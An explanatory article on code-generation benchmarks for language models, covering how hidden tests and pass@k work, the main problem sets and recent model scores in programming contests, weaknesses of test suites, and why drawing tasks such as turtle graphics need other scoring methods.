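# Programming benchmarks for language models and the drawing tasks they leave out

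## How a programming benchmark works

A programming benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and an automatic way to check whether a program solves each one. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write code. For each task, the model writes a program and testing software runs it. The model's score is the share of tasks it solves. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of short puzzles like those in job interviews and programming contests. People often call these puzzles LeetCode problems, after a website where programmers practise for such interviews.

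The answer to each of these puzzles is a number, a word or a list, so a computer can compare a program's answer with the expected one. But people also write code to draw charts, animate diagrams or lay out web pages, where the result is something to look at. Some researchers have built separate datasets for such programs. Whether those datasets are necessary depends partly on how ordinary benchmarks test programs.

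### One problem from prompt to verdict

A typical benchmark problem has a prompt, the text the model receives, and a reference solution, a program the benchmark's makers trust to be correct. It also has hidden tests, which are pairs of inputs and expected outputs withheld from the model. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of recent contest problems, stores each problem in this form, with about 17 tests per problem.

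LeetCode's third problem is a good example. The task, as given in Doocs' *3. Longest Substring Without Repeating Characters*, a page in an open collection of LeetCode solutions, is to find the length of the longest stretch of a string in which no character occurs twice. The page gives three examples: the answer is 3 for "abcabcbb", because of "abc"; 1 for "bbbbb"; and 3 for "pwwkew". The string may be empty and has at most 50,000 characters. LeetCode also supplies the opening lines of the program, including the function's name, so that the testing software can call it. The model writes the rest.

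The reference solution slides a window along the string. The right edge moves forward one character at a time, and whenever the new character is already in the window, the left edge moves right until the repeat is gone. On "abcabcbb" the window grows to "abc", becomes "bca", "cab" and "abc" again, then shrinks to "cb" and "b". The program records the greatest length, 3.

LeetCode keeps its tests private, so benchmark makers often have to create their own. For *LeetCodeDataset* (2025), Xia, Shen and colleagues took solutions from public repositories, including Doocs's, and submitted them to LeetCode to confirm that the site accepted them. A language model then generated inputs, first simple and then harder, averaging more than 100 per problem. Running the accepted solution on each input gave the expected output. *EffiBench* (2024), a benchmark for the efficiency of generated code, includes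 the longest-substring problem with 100 generated tests.

Next, the testing software runs the model's program on the hidden inputs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, because nobody has checked what the program does. In OpenAI's *human-eval*, the testing software for an early benchmark called HumanEval, the line that executes programs is disabled by default so that users see the safety warning first.

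One program reads along the string and, at each repeated character, discards what it has and starts again from that character. It returns the correct answers, 3, 1 and 3, on the three examples. On "dvdf" it returns 2 because it discards the "v" when it reaches the second "d". The right answer is 3, for "vdf", so the program fails a hidden test with that input. A second program checks every possible stretch. Its logic is sound, but a string of 50,000 characters has about 1.25 billion stretches, and the program runs out of time. A third program uses the sliding window, whose two edges move at most 100,000 times in total on such a string, and it passes.

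Kattis' *How judging is done* describes how one contest platform checks programs. The judging software compiles the program, restarts it for each secret test, in a fixed order, and stops at the first error. Verdicts include "Wrong Answer", "Time Limit Exceeded" and "Run Time Error", which means a crash. The time limit applies to each test separately. "Accepted" means that the program solved the problem "as far as we could tell".

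Functional correctness means giving the required output on every allowed input. No one can try every string of up to 50,000 characters, so passing the hidden tests is only an estimate of correctness. The older practice of comparing the text of the model's program with the text of the reference solution is worse, because a correct program can share little text with the reference. For example, a program that stores the last position of each character solves the same puzzle as the sliding window but looks quite different. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They scored a model's programs with BLEU, a measure of textual similarity from machine translation, and the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily.

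### From verdicts to a score: pass@k

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. The standard score, pass@k, accounts for this by measuring the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from a model passes all the tests of a problem.

If each program passes with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The trouble is that nobody knows p. One can sample exactly k programs and note whether any of them passes, as Kulal and colleagues did in 2019, but this gives a bare yes or no for each problem and the result swings from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues kept the metric and changed the estimate. They sampled a larger number n of programs (200, for values of k up to 100), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

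pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all the groups of k programs that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the groups made up entirely of failures. Their ratio is therefore the chance that a group picked at random contains no working program.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the longest-substring problem and three pass. For k = 1, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, which is the share of programs that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. A benchmark's score is the average over all its problems. If the model failed all ten attempts at a second problem, its pass@5 over the two problems would be 0.458.

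A simpler method is to put the observed share, 0.3, in place of p and calculate 1 − 0.7^5, which is 0.832, but this method's results are too low on average. Suppose a model's true p is 0.3, so that its true pass@5 is 0.832. Over many tests of ten samples each, the simpler method's results average about 0.760, while those of Chen and colleagues' formula average exactly 0.832, though a single result can be too low or too high (one pass gives 0.5, three give 0.917). The formula is unbiased because any given group of k programs fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the ratio is an average over all such groups. The simpler method in effect allows the same program into a group more than once, and a second copy of a failure adds no new chance of success.

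The shortcut also underestimates the score by less as n grows, so a laboratory that tests a model with 200 samples would tend to report a higher score than one that tests the same model with 10. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for instance, still uses the unbiased formula, which requires at least k samples.

A model can have a high pass@k for larger k even if most of its programs are wrong. The model in the example writes a wrong program seven times out of ten and still has a pass@5 of 0.917, because only one of the five programs has to work. That score is useful to someone who can pick out the working program, such as a person with a full set of tests. Pass@1, which Jain and colleagues report, is more useful to someone who asks for one program and uses it as it comes.

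### What makes a problem LeetCode-style

A LeetCode-style problem is a short, self-contained programming task stated in text. Testing software checks a solution by comparing its output values with the expected ones. A problem from a timed competition, such as those on the sites Codeforces and AtCoder, is also a contest problem. The longest-substring task is typical in that its statement contains everything the solver needs to know, its answer is one short program, and that program returns a value to check.

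The format limits running time and memory. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers about 16,000 submissions by 16 models to LeetCode's own judge, on 100 recent problems. Of these runs, 7.3% exceeded the time limit and 0.9% exceeded the memory limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *EvoCodeBench* also runs on LeetCode's judge, value the format's strictness because a fixed interface and exact input-output behaviour turn small mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, into visible failures.

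This strictness comes partly from what benchmark makers leave out. Jain and colleagues dropped problems with images, problems with several correct answers, and problems that ask the solver to construct a data structure, the last two because they are poorly suited to comparison with a stored output. Xia and colleagues kept only problems with a single function to call. Contest judges are somewhat more flexible, and Kattis notes that some of its problems have many acceptable answers. Still, tasks that are easier to grade by comparing values are more likely to end up in a benchmark.

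### A task with no value to compare

*TURTLEAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026) presents a benchmark built largely from exercises on XLogoOnline, a website where schoolchildren learn to program by drawing. The exercises use turtle graphics, in which commands move and turn a cursor, called the turtle, that draws a line as it moves. In one task the model is given a picture of a flower made of twelve dodecagons (twelve-sided polygons), each rotated 30 degrees from the last, and has to write a function called `draw` that reproduces it.

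The solution is short. The turtle moves forward 50 units and turns left 30 degrees, and after doing this twelve times it has drawn one dodecagon and returned to its starting point. It then turns left another 30 degrees and draws the next one, until twelve dodecagons form the flower.

The procedure that worked for the string puzzle cannot check whether this function draws correctly. The function moves the turtle without returning anything, so in Python its return value is the placeholder None. The reference solution also returns None, so the test passes, but a function that leaves the canvas blank would pass too. More tests would not help, because the turtle is the function's only input and there are no others to try.

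Comparing the turtle's movements instead would reject some correct programs, because a program that turns right at every step where another turns left draws exactly the same flower with different commands. Comparing the finished images pixel by pixel works better, but Wen and colleagues point out that it would count the same square drawn in two places as two different drawings. Drawing programs therefore need their own scoring method, and each possible method involves deciding which differences matter.

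### Pictures in the question and pictures in the answer

The flower task has an image in both the question and the answer, but a task can have one without the other. In a visual-input task, an image states all or part of the problem. In a visual-output task, the program must produce something to be looked at. *TurtleBench* (2024), an earlier set of turtle tasks, gives patterns as an image, a verbal description or both. Its introduction recalls a well-known case with no image in the question, in which a language model with no visual training data drew a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing package for the typesetting system LaTeX. Some LeetCode problems, by contrast, include a diagram in the statement but don't require visual output. Zhang and colleagues keep those diagrams so that models see what human solvers see, and LeetCode's judge checks the answers as values.

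| | The program produces values | The program produces a picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Text states the task** | Longest stretch without repeated characters | A unicorn in TikZ, from a written request |
| **An image states the task, or part of it** | A LeetCode problem with a diagram | The flower of twelve dodecagons |

*Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of code generation that involves images, writes such tasks as formulas. Ordinary code generation is C = LLM(T), where a language model turns a text T into a program C. For the flower, the formula is C = MLLM(I, T), where I is the image and MLLM is a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text. A third case has two steps, C = MLLM(I, Q) and then A = Execute(C, I). The model writes a program from an image and a question Q about it, and running the program on that image gives the answer A, such as the number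 of objects in a photograph.

That third formula and the LeetCode problem with a diagram both belong in the lower left of the table. In the survey's case the program itself has to process the image, while in the LeetCode problem only the model sees the diagram and the program works on ordinary numbers or strings.

The gap in the first formula that matters more here is that it describes what goes into the model but not what comes out of the program, so it fits the substring puzzle and the unicorn equally well. Whether hidden tests work depends on that output. A diagram in the question may make a problem harder for the model without changing how the judge grades it, but if the program outputs a picture, the judge no longer has the kind of output it compares.

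### Test strength and task coverage

Researchers use "coverage" for two properties of a benchmark, so arguments about them can easily be confused. One is test strength, which is how well a problem's tests catch wrong programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) calls something very close to this "fault coverage". Weak tests inflate scores. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval's problems, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%.

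Task coverage refers to the kinds of programming work a benchmark contains and their proportions. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) had five annotators label each HumanEval problem by the main programming concept it requires. Five basic concepts, including mathematics and simple control flow, accounted for 72.1% of the problems, while trees and graphs did not appear.

A benchmark can cover a wide range of problems but have few tests for each, or the reverse. The benchmark that Yadav and colleagues built in response spreads 185 problems almost evenly over 38 concepts, but has only 3.7 tests per problem on average. The benchmark by Xia and colleagues has more than 100 tests per problem, but all its problems are LeetCode puzzles. Adding tests to a string puzzle makes the result more reliable, but gives no evidence of whether the same model can draw the flower.

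## The main problem sets and how models score on them

The best-known problem sets differ mainly in where their problems come from. Researchers and volunteers wrote the problems for the earliest sets. Later teams collected thousands of problems from contest sites, and the more recent sets add new contest problems as they appear, since a model may already have seen the solutions to old ones. Models have improved so quickly on all of these sets that many published scores, including some from 2025, reflect weaknesses that have since disappeared.

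### From handwritten functions to fresh contest problems

HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 problems, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand so that they would not appear in training data taken from the web. Each prompt gives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, which had a pass@1 of 28.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later reached 92%, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites that score as a sign of how little room for improvement was left on HumanEval.

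MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) appeared the same year. It has 974 short tasks written by crowd workers, with three tests each. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts MBPP and HumanEval among the sets where the best models now score too close to the top for a single success rate to separate them.

APPS, also from 2021, took its problems from Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, sites where programmers practise or compete. According to *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2025), it has 10,000 problems, half for training and half for testing, with 131,836 tests and 232,444 human solutions, or about 13 tests and 23 solutions per problem. CodeContests followed in 2022, built by DeepMind to train AlphaCode, a system that wrote a large number of programs for each problem and filtered them before submitting a few. AlphaCode finished, on average, in the top 54.3% of participants in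 Codeforces contests. This was remarkable at the time because it meant that a program could compete with the typical contestant.

Other researchers, including Xia and colleagues, took their problems from LeetCode. EffiBench uses 1,000 problems from the site and compares the running time and memory use of a model's program with those of a human solution.

Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces problems and kept each problem's release date, so testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. LiveCodeBench has remained a standard benchmark longer than HumanEval did, but scores on it have also risen. The developers of GLM 4.6 reported 82.8% in September 2025, and DeepSeek reported 93.5% for its V4 Pro model in April 2026. The top models now score close together on the *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that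 tests models. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, and the model in seventh place had 88.22%. Gemini 3.8 Flash came third with 89.48%, at about a thirteenth of the leader's price per token. Vals AI now marks the benchmark as archived.

Two further sets, OJBench and ICPC-Eval, use only harder contest problems. OJBench combines problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, with problems from China's national olympiad. ICPC-Eval has 118 ICPC problems and lets a model see how its program failed and try again, so its score covers repair as well as the first attempt.

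The table gives the main figures, and most of its problem counts come from comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Padwal. InteractBench and CodeGolf Bench, in the last two rows, change the task.

| Set | Problems | Source | Tests | Languages | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | 164 | Written by hand | 7.7 per problem | Python | pass@k |
| MBPP (2021) | 974 | Crowd workers | 3 per problem | Python | All tests passed |
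| APPS (2021) | 10,000 | Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis, Codeforces | About 13 per problem | Python | Share of tests passed; share of problems solved |
| CodeContests (2022) | 13,328 for training | Mainly Codeforces | Contest tests and generated ones | C++, Python, Java | Problems solved within a limited number of submissions |
| EffiBench (2024) | 1,000 | LeetCode | 100 per problem, generated | Python | Time and memory against a human solution |
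| LiveCodeBench (2024) | 511 | LeetCode, AtCoder, Codeforces | About 17 per problem | Python | pass@1 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (2025) | 584 | Codeforces, ICPC, IOI | The contest's full set | C++ | pass@1 by difficulty; Elo rating |
| OJBench (2025) | 232 | China's national olympiad, ICPC | Contest tests | C++, Python | All tests passed |
| ICPC-Eval (2025) | 118 | ICPC | Run locally | C++ | Solved within K attempts, with feedback |
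| InteractBench (2026) | 322 | Codeforces, AtCoder, IOI, ICPC | 100 per problem, or the official set | C++ in the published runs | Right answer within a limit on queries |
| CodeGolf Bench (2025) | 115 | code.golf | The site's hidden tests | 60 | Length of program against human entries |

### How a contest rating works

A pass rate means little without knowing how hard the problems are, because 50% on beginners' exercises and 50% on olympiad problems are very different results. Contest sites have a way of putting difficulty on a scale. Codeforces gives each contestant a rating, which goes up or down after every contest, using a version of the Elo system from chess. Problems have ratings on the same scale. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it. In the standard Elo formula, a contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

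P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

A contestant rated 2,000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2,000, about 9% for one rated 2,400, and about 0.3% for one rated 3,000.

The same formula can be used in reverse to rate a model. Codesota's leaderboard page *LiveCodeBench Pro* describes how that benchmark treats the model as a virtual Codeforces contestant and looks for the rating that best explains its results. If a model solves problems rated 1,500 and 2,000 and fails one rated 2,500, the rating that makes this record most likely is about 2,260. At that rating, the model's probabilities of solving the three problems are 0.99, 0.81 and 0.20, which add up to 2, the number it solved.

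If the model had solved all three, the formula alone could not produce a rating, because a higher rating would always fit a perfect record better. The fitting method avoids this by starting from an assumption about how ratings are usually spread, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. The more of a set a model solves, the more its rating depends on that assumption.

Zheng and colleagues also convert each rating into a position among human contestants. The other common way to compare models with people is to give a model the problems from a real contest, under the contest's rules, and see where it would have finished. The two methods can produce quite different results for the same model, because a contest allows many submissions and LiveCodeBench Pro's pass@1 allows one.

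### LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025

By early 2025 several companies had reported that their models outperformed most competitive programmers. With access to a terminal and a search engine, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reportedly had Codeforces ratings above 2,700, in the top 0.1% of participants. Zheng and colleagues built LiveCodeBench Pro to examine such claims. They took 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. They left out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. They collected each problem during the contest, before solutions or discussions appeared online. The contests' organisers had already checked whether faulty or slow programs could pass the tests.

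LiveCodeBench Pro sorts its problems into three tiers by Codeforces rating. Easy problems are rated up to 2,000, and a world-class contestant can usually solve one in about 15 minutes with textbook techniques. Medium problems are rated up to 3,000 and require combining several known algorithms with some mathematical insight. Hard problems are rated above 3,000, and more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve them.

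Olympiad medallists then labelled every problem by topic and by the kind of thinking it takes. In a knowledge-heavy problem, the solver mostly needs to know the right technique. In one example, the solver gets two strings of zeros and ones and must find how many digits of the shorter string have to change for it to appear inside the longer one. Checking each position separately takes too long for strings of a million digits, but someone who knows the fast Fourier transform, a method for multiplying long sequences quickly, can count the mismatches at all positions at once.

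Solving an observation-heavy problem depends on noticing something. In one such problem, two players take turns painting pairs of neighbouring cells white. Alice must include a red cell in each pair and Bob a blue one, and the player who cannot move loses. The player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the numbers are equal, the result depends only on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate. Brute-forcing small cases reveals a pattern that repeats every 34 cells, and a contestant who has seen it can write the program in fewer than twenty lines.

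The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, with one attempt at each and no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 25.4% of the medium problems, and GPT-4o solved none of them. None of the 20 models solved a hard problem. o4-mini-high's rating of 2,116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. GPT-4o's rating was 592.

A person with o4-mini-high's rating of 2,116 would probably also have scored zero on the hard problems. The Elo formula gives that person about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and less for anything harder. It gives the same person about a 97% chance on a problem rated 1,500 and a 10% chance on one rated 2,500, but o4-mini-high missed about one easy problem in six and solved more than half of the medium ones. The model was therefore less consistent than a person with the same rating, a difference that the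 rating averages out.

The medallists' labels help explain this. Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings varied much more by topic than people's did. o4-mini-high rated above grandmaster, one of Codeforces' highest titles, in combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a data structure for answering questions about ranges of a list). Most models rated below 1,500 on greedy, game-theory and other observation-heavy problems, and every model had trouble with problems that require handling many separate cases.

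The medallists also read 125 of o3-mini's failed programs line by line and compared them with 125 failed programs by people of similar rating. The model's failures came more often from a wrong idea and less often from faulty code. Its programs frequently gave wrong answers even on the sample inputs in the problem statement. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the model made poor use of the information it had. That is a fair reading, but human contestants, unlike the models in this test, can run a program on the samples before submitting it.

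### What later models score

The results from June 2025 are out of date. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports LiveCodeBench Pro scores for newer models, averaged over eight runs each. GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, solved 83.8% of the problems on one attempt each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 78.2%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 66.4%. GLM-5.2's score on the whole set is slightly higher than o4-mini-high's on the easy tier alone, though the comparison is rough because the set grows over time and the two studies may not have used exactly the same problems.

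Ratings have also risen. Another leaderboard, LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro*, rated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887 in the spring of 2026, compared with 1,992 for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2,887 solves about one in three problems rated 3,000, so a score of zero on the hard tier would now be unlikely.

Part of the improvement comes from training on this kind of problem. Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 22,000 contest problems, excluded those in the benchmarks they planned to use, and had a stronger model write 1.2 million worked solutions for a small model to learn from. This training raised the small model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 70.7%. Further training, which rewarded the model only for programs that earned full marks, raised it to 71.6%. The model also improved on IOI and ICPC problems it had not seen, so it had learned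 more than a list of answers. Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming. The 54-point gain from a few rounds of specialised training suggests that a contest score can rise a lot without showing how much a model has improved at other programming work.

### Models in the contests themselves

Programming contests provide the strongest evidence that models have caught up with people, because their problems are new and the human scores are public.

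At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three share one computer for five hours. A problem counts only if a program passes every hidden test. Ties go to the team with less penalty time, which is the time taken to solve each problem plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong submission on that problem. In 2025, the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to the technology news site The Decoder. GPT-5 produced the solutions to 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the hardest, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission.

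There is no 2026 result to compare with this yet. The ICPC had scheduled its next finals, in Dubai, for November 2026, but its event page now lists April 4 to 9, 2027.

In the IOI, contestants compete alone over two days, and each of the six problems is worth up to 100 points. Every problem has subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow program can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. An OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024. Another OpenAI system scored at gold-medal level in 2025, ahead of all but five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

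In August 2026, a system run by Ficek and colleagues outscored every contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in Tashkent. They ran it during the contest, before the problems became public, with the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, well above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. The best of the nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also gives this score for Xu. The organisers did not supervise the system's run or include it in the rankings.

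The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote 200 programs for a problem. The software then chose ten that differed as much as possible, to avoid wasting submissions on near-copies, and sent them to the judge, which returned a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model was given those scores and a few of its earlier programs, and tried to earn the missing points. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs. It also wrote generators for test inputs, and the software ran every program on 100 of these inputs to help choose the final ten.

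This machinery accounts for much of the result. On the previous year's problems, the version of the model that competed averaged 52.8% of the marks (about 317 points) in single attempts, well short of that year's gold threshold of 438.3. The live run also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors, so Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under the same rules but with unequal resources. Luck played a smaller part. When they later ran a simpler version of the system five times on the 2026 problems, it averaged 521.72 points. Its lowest score, 495.0, would have put it just behind Xu.

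AtCoder's World Tour Finals, an annual event in Japan, have two divisions, and models have now won both. Contestants in the algorithm division write efficient programs that give exact answers. The heuristic division sets one open-ended problem with no known best solution, such as a large scheduling puzzle, and contestants compete for the highest score. Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% in the ten-hour 2025 heuristic final, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, finishing ahead of 804 people with a method that outperformed the one the problem setters intended.

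Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won by a wide margin at the 2026 finals on a heuristic problem that the organisers had chosen to favour people. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

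Two hours into the algorithm final, the system had failed several times on the two hardest problems. It solved the first of them after about three hours. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said that in tests on earlier contests the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. He said its model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small amount of extra software to run it at scale. Six months earlier, he said, they could not have solved most of these problems. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the problems were new and the system had no internet access. The system solved problems that the world's best contestants could not, which is hard to reconcile with the view, reasonable in June 2025, that hard contest problems were beyond language models.

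### Problems that hide information and programs that must be short

One response to rising scores is to change what the program has to do. In an ordinary contest problem, the program receives all its input at the start. Li and colleagues built InteractBench from 322 problems where the program must request information while it runs. A second program, the interactor, holds the hidden data and answers a limited number of queries in a fixed format.

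Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the program must find the position of the k-th zero in a hidden list of zeros and ones. It can query the sum of any stretch of the list. Suppose the list is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the program must find the third zero. The first four entries sum to 2, so two of them are zeros and the third zero must be further right. Entries five and six also sum to 2, so neither is a zero. A third query shows that entry seven is 0, so the answer is 7. A program that queried the entries one at a time would need seven queries and would fail if the limit were three.

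Interactive problems were rare in earlier sets. LiveCodeBench Pro has 21 among its 584, and o4-mini-high's rating on those fell to about 1,500. One reason they are rare is that each needs a working interactor. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview draft the interactors and test inputs. They kept a draft only if it gave the same verdicts as the original contest on 15 accepted and 15 rejected human programs, and also rejected 15 programs that they had deliberately damaged. Human experts finished the 31 problems on which the models kept failing. Li and colleagues then included both models among those they tested. The models' role in drafting could in principle have given them an advantage, though the check against real contest verdicts limits it.

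Even the strongest of the 16 model configurations had limited success. Most failures were ordinary mistakes in the algorithm, but many programs broke the rules of the exchange or sent too many queries. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among those tested, and the AtCoder result suggests that the gap may be narrower now.

Padwal's CodeGolf Bench uses ordinary programming problems, but the goal is to write the shortest program that works, as in the hobby of code golf. A loop of several lines could print the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n and would pass any test, but a golfer would write `print(n*(n+1)//2)`, which takes 17 characters. The benchmark's 115 problems come from the website code.golf, which accepts programs in 60 languages and keeps people's solutions private unless they choose to publish them.

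A program that fails any test scores zero, and one that passes them all receives a percentile based on how short it is compared with human solutions to the same problem. Because people keep finding shorter solutions, the same program can score worse from one year to the next. Models therefore take longer to reach the top of the scale than they would with a plain pass rate.

Padwal tested nine models from early 2025 in Python and C++, giving each ten attempts per problem and counting only the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average percentile of 70.97. But only 25.2% of its C++ programs worked on the first attempt, against 43.2% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a lower percentile. Trying to write the shortest possible program probably makes errors more likely, and a best-of-ten score hides this.

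CodeGolf Bench also has a category called "Art", in which programs print pictures made of text characters. In Python, the two strongest models scored about 80% on these tasks, making Art one of their best categories. Because the pictures are text, the site can compare them with the expected output character by character, as it does for every other problem.

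## Whether passing the tests shows that the code is right

A benchmark's pass rate can differ from the share of programs that are correct, which is how readers usually interpret it. The rate can be too high because the tests check too little and let wrong programs through, or too low because some tests reject correct programs. A model can also score too high because it saw the answers in training. When the best models have nearly the same score, even accurate scores don't show which model is better.

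### A wrong program that passes

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* gives an example from HumanEval. Problem 58 calls for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line removes repeats by passing them through a set, a Python collection that does not keep order, so the returned list can be out of order.

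HumanEval's tests do not catch this. On the lists 4, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, 4, the program returns the right answer, 2, 3, 4, only by luck. Python keeps a small set of whole numbers in a table of eight slots and picks each number's slot from its remainder when divided by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, the 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first, so the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

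The input that exposed the mistake came from EvalPlus, a system for adding tests to existing benchmarks. EvalPlus gives ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and a few existing inputs, and prompts it for harder ones, which yields about 30 per problem. Having a model write hundreds more would be slow and expensive, so ordinary software alters these 30 according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list, or cutting a piece out of a string. Each valid result goes back into the pool to be altered again.

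Some altered inputs break a problem's rules, such as a negative number where the problem allows only positive ones. The EvalPlus team therefore wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded any input that violated them. The software then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares the answers.

The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average, about 80 times as many as the original. The table shows pass@1 for five of the 26 models, using for each problem the single program to which the model assigns the highest probability.

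| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had passed HumanEval failed the longer tests. The longer tests also put the Phind and WizardCoder models ahead of ChatGPT, which neither had beaten on the original tests, although WizardCoder led by only two problems.

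Most of the added tests turned out to be unnecessary. The EvalPlus team cut the set to about 16 tests per problem, choosing tests that together ran every branch of the reference solution, caught bugs planted in it, and caught wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the short set, close to its 76.2% on the full one. The most useful tests were those that had already caught another model's mistake.

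EvalPlus takes its expected answers from the reference solutions, so a mistake in one of those would produce wrong tests. The team found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and rewrote the whole set. One of the 18 checks whether a date is valid. One of its conditions should limit the day to 30 in April, June, September and November, but a pair of brackets is missing, so Python applies the limit to every month and the solution rejects December 31, 1999. The error survived because none of HumanEval's original tests included such a date.

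### Tests that reject correct programs

CodeContests, DeepMind's large training set, also got most of its tests by altering existing inputs, and nobody checked whether the altered inputs obeyed each problem's rules. For example, a problem might ask for an ordering of jobs that respects the dependencies between them, and its rules might forbid circular dependencies. A random alteration can easily make two jobs depend on each other, and then no correct order exists. The reference solution's output still becomes the expected answer, and a correct program that prints something else fails.

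*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced these tests. For each problem, a language model writes a generator, a program that builds inputs of a chosen size and kind. Another model writes a validator, a program that checks every input against the problem's rules and reports any violation so that the first model can correct its generator. Because the generator is a program, it can build a network with a million points, which no model could type out directly. Tests of that size are needed to catch programs that are correct but too slow.

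Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests and found that only 67.1% were valid. CodeContests also stored only one output per input and compared answers with it, so it could reject correct programs. About a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one correct output, as the job-ordering problem does. Wang and colleagues had a model write a checker for such problems. For job ordering, the checker would read the program's list and confirm that each job comes after those it depends on.

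They then measured how accurate the tests were, using 1.72 million programs submitted to contests, each with a known verdict. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that they reject. Good tests score high on both. In more than 4,000 of the roughly 10,000 problems examined, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. These tests would look excellent if judged only by their true negative rate.

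With 98 tests per problem, the new set has almost twice as many problems as the original that score at least 0.9 on both measures. Even a version with 25 tests per problem has over 80% more of them than the original, which has 101 tests per problem. The gain in training was smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with each set, rewarding it only for programs that passed every test. Its pass rate on LiveCodeBench's medium problems was 81.2% with the new set and 78.6% with the old. They used only the best problems from the new set, so some of the difference may come from leaving out bad problems.

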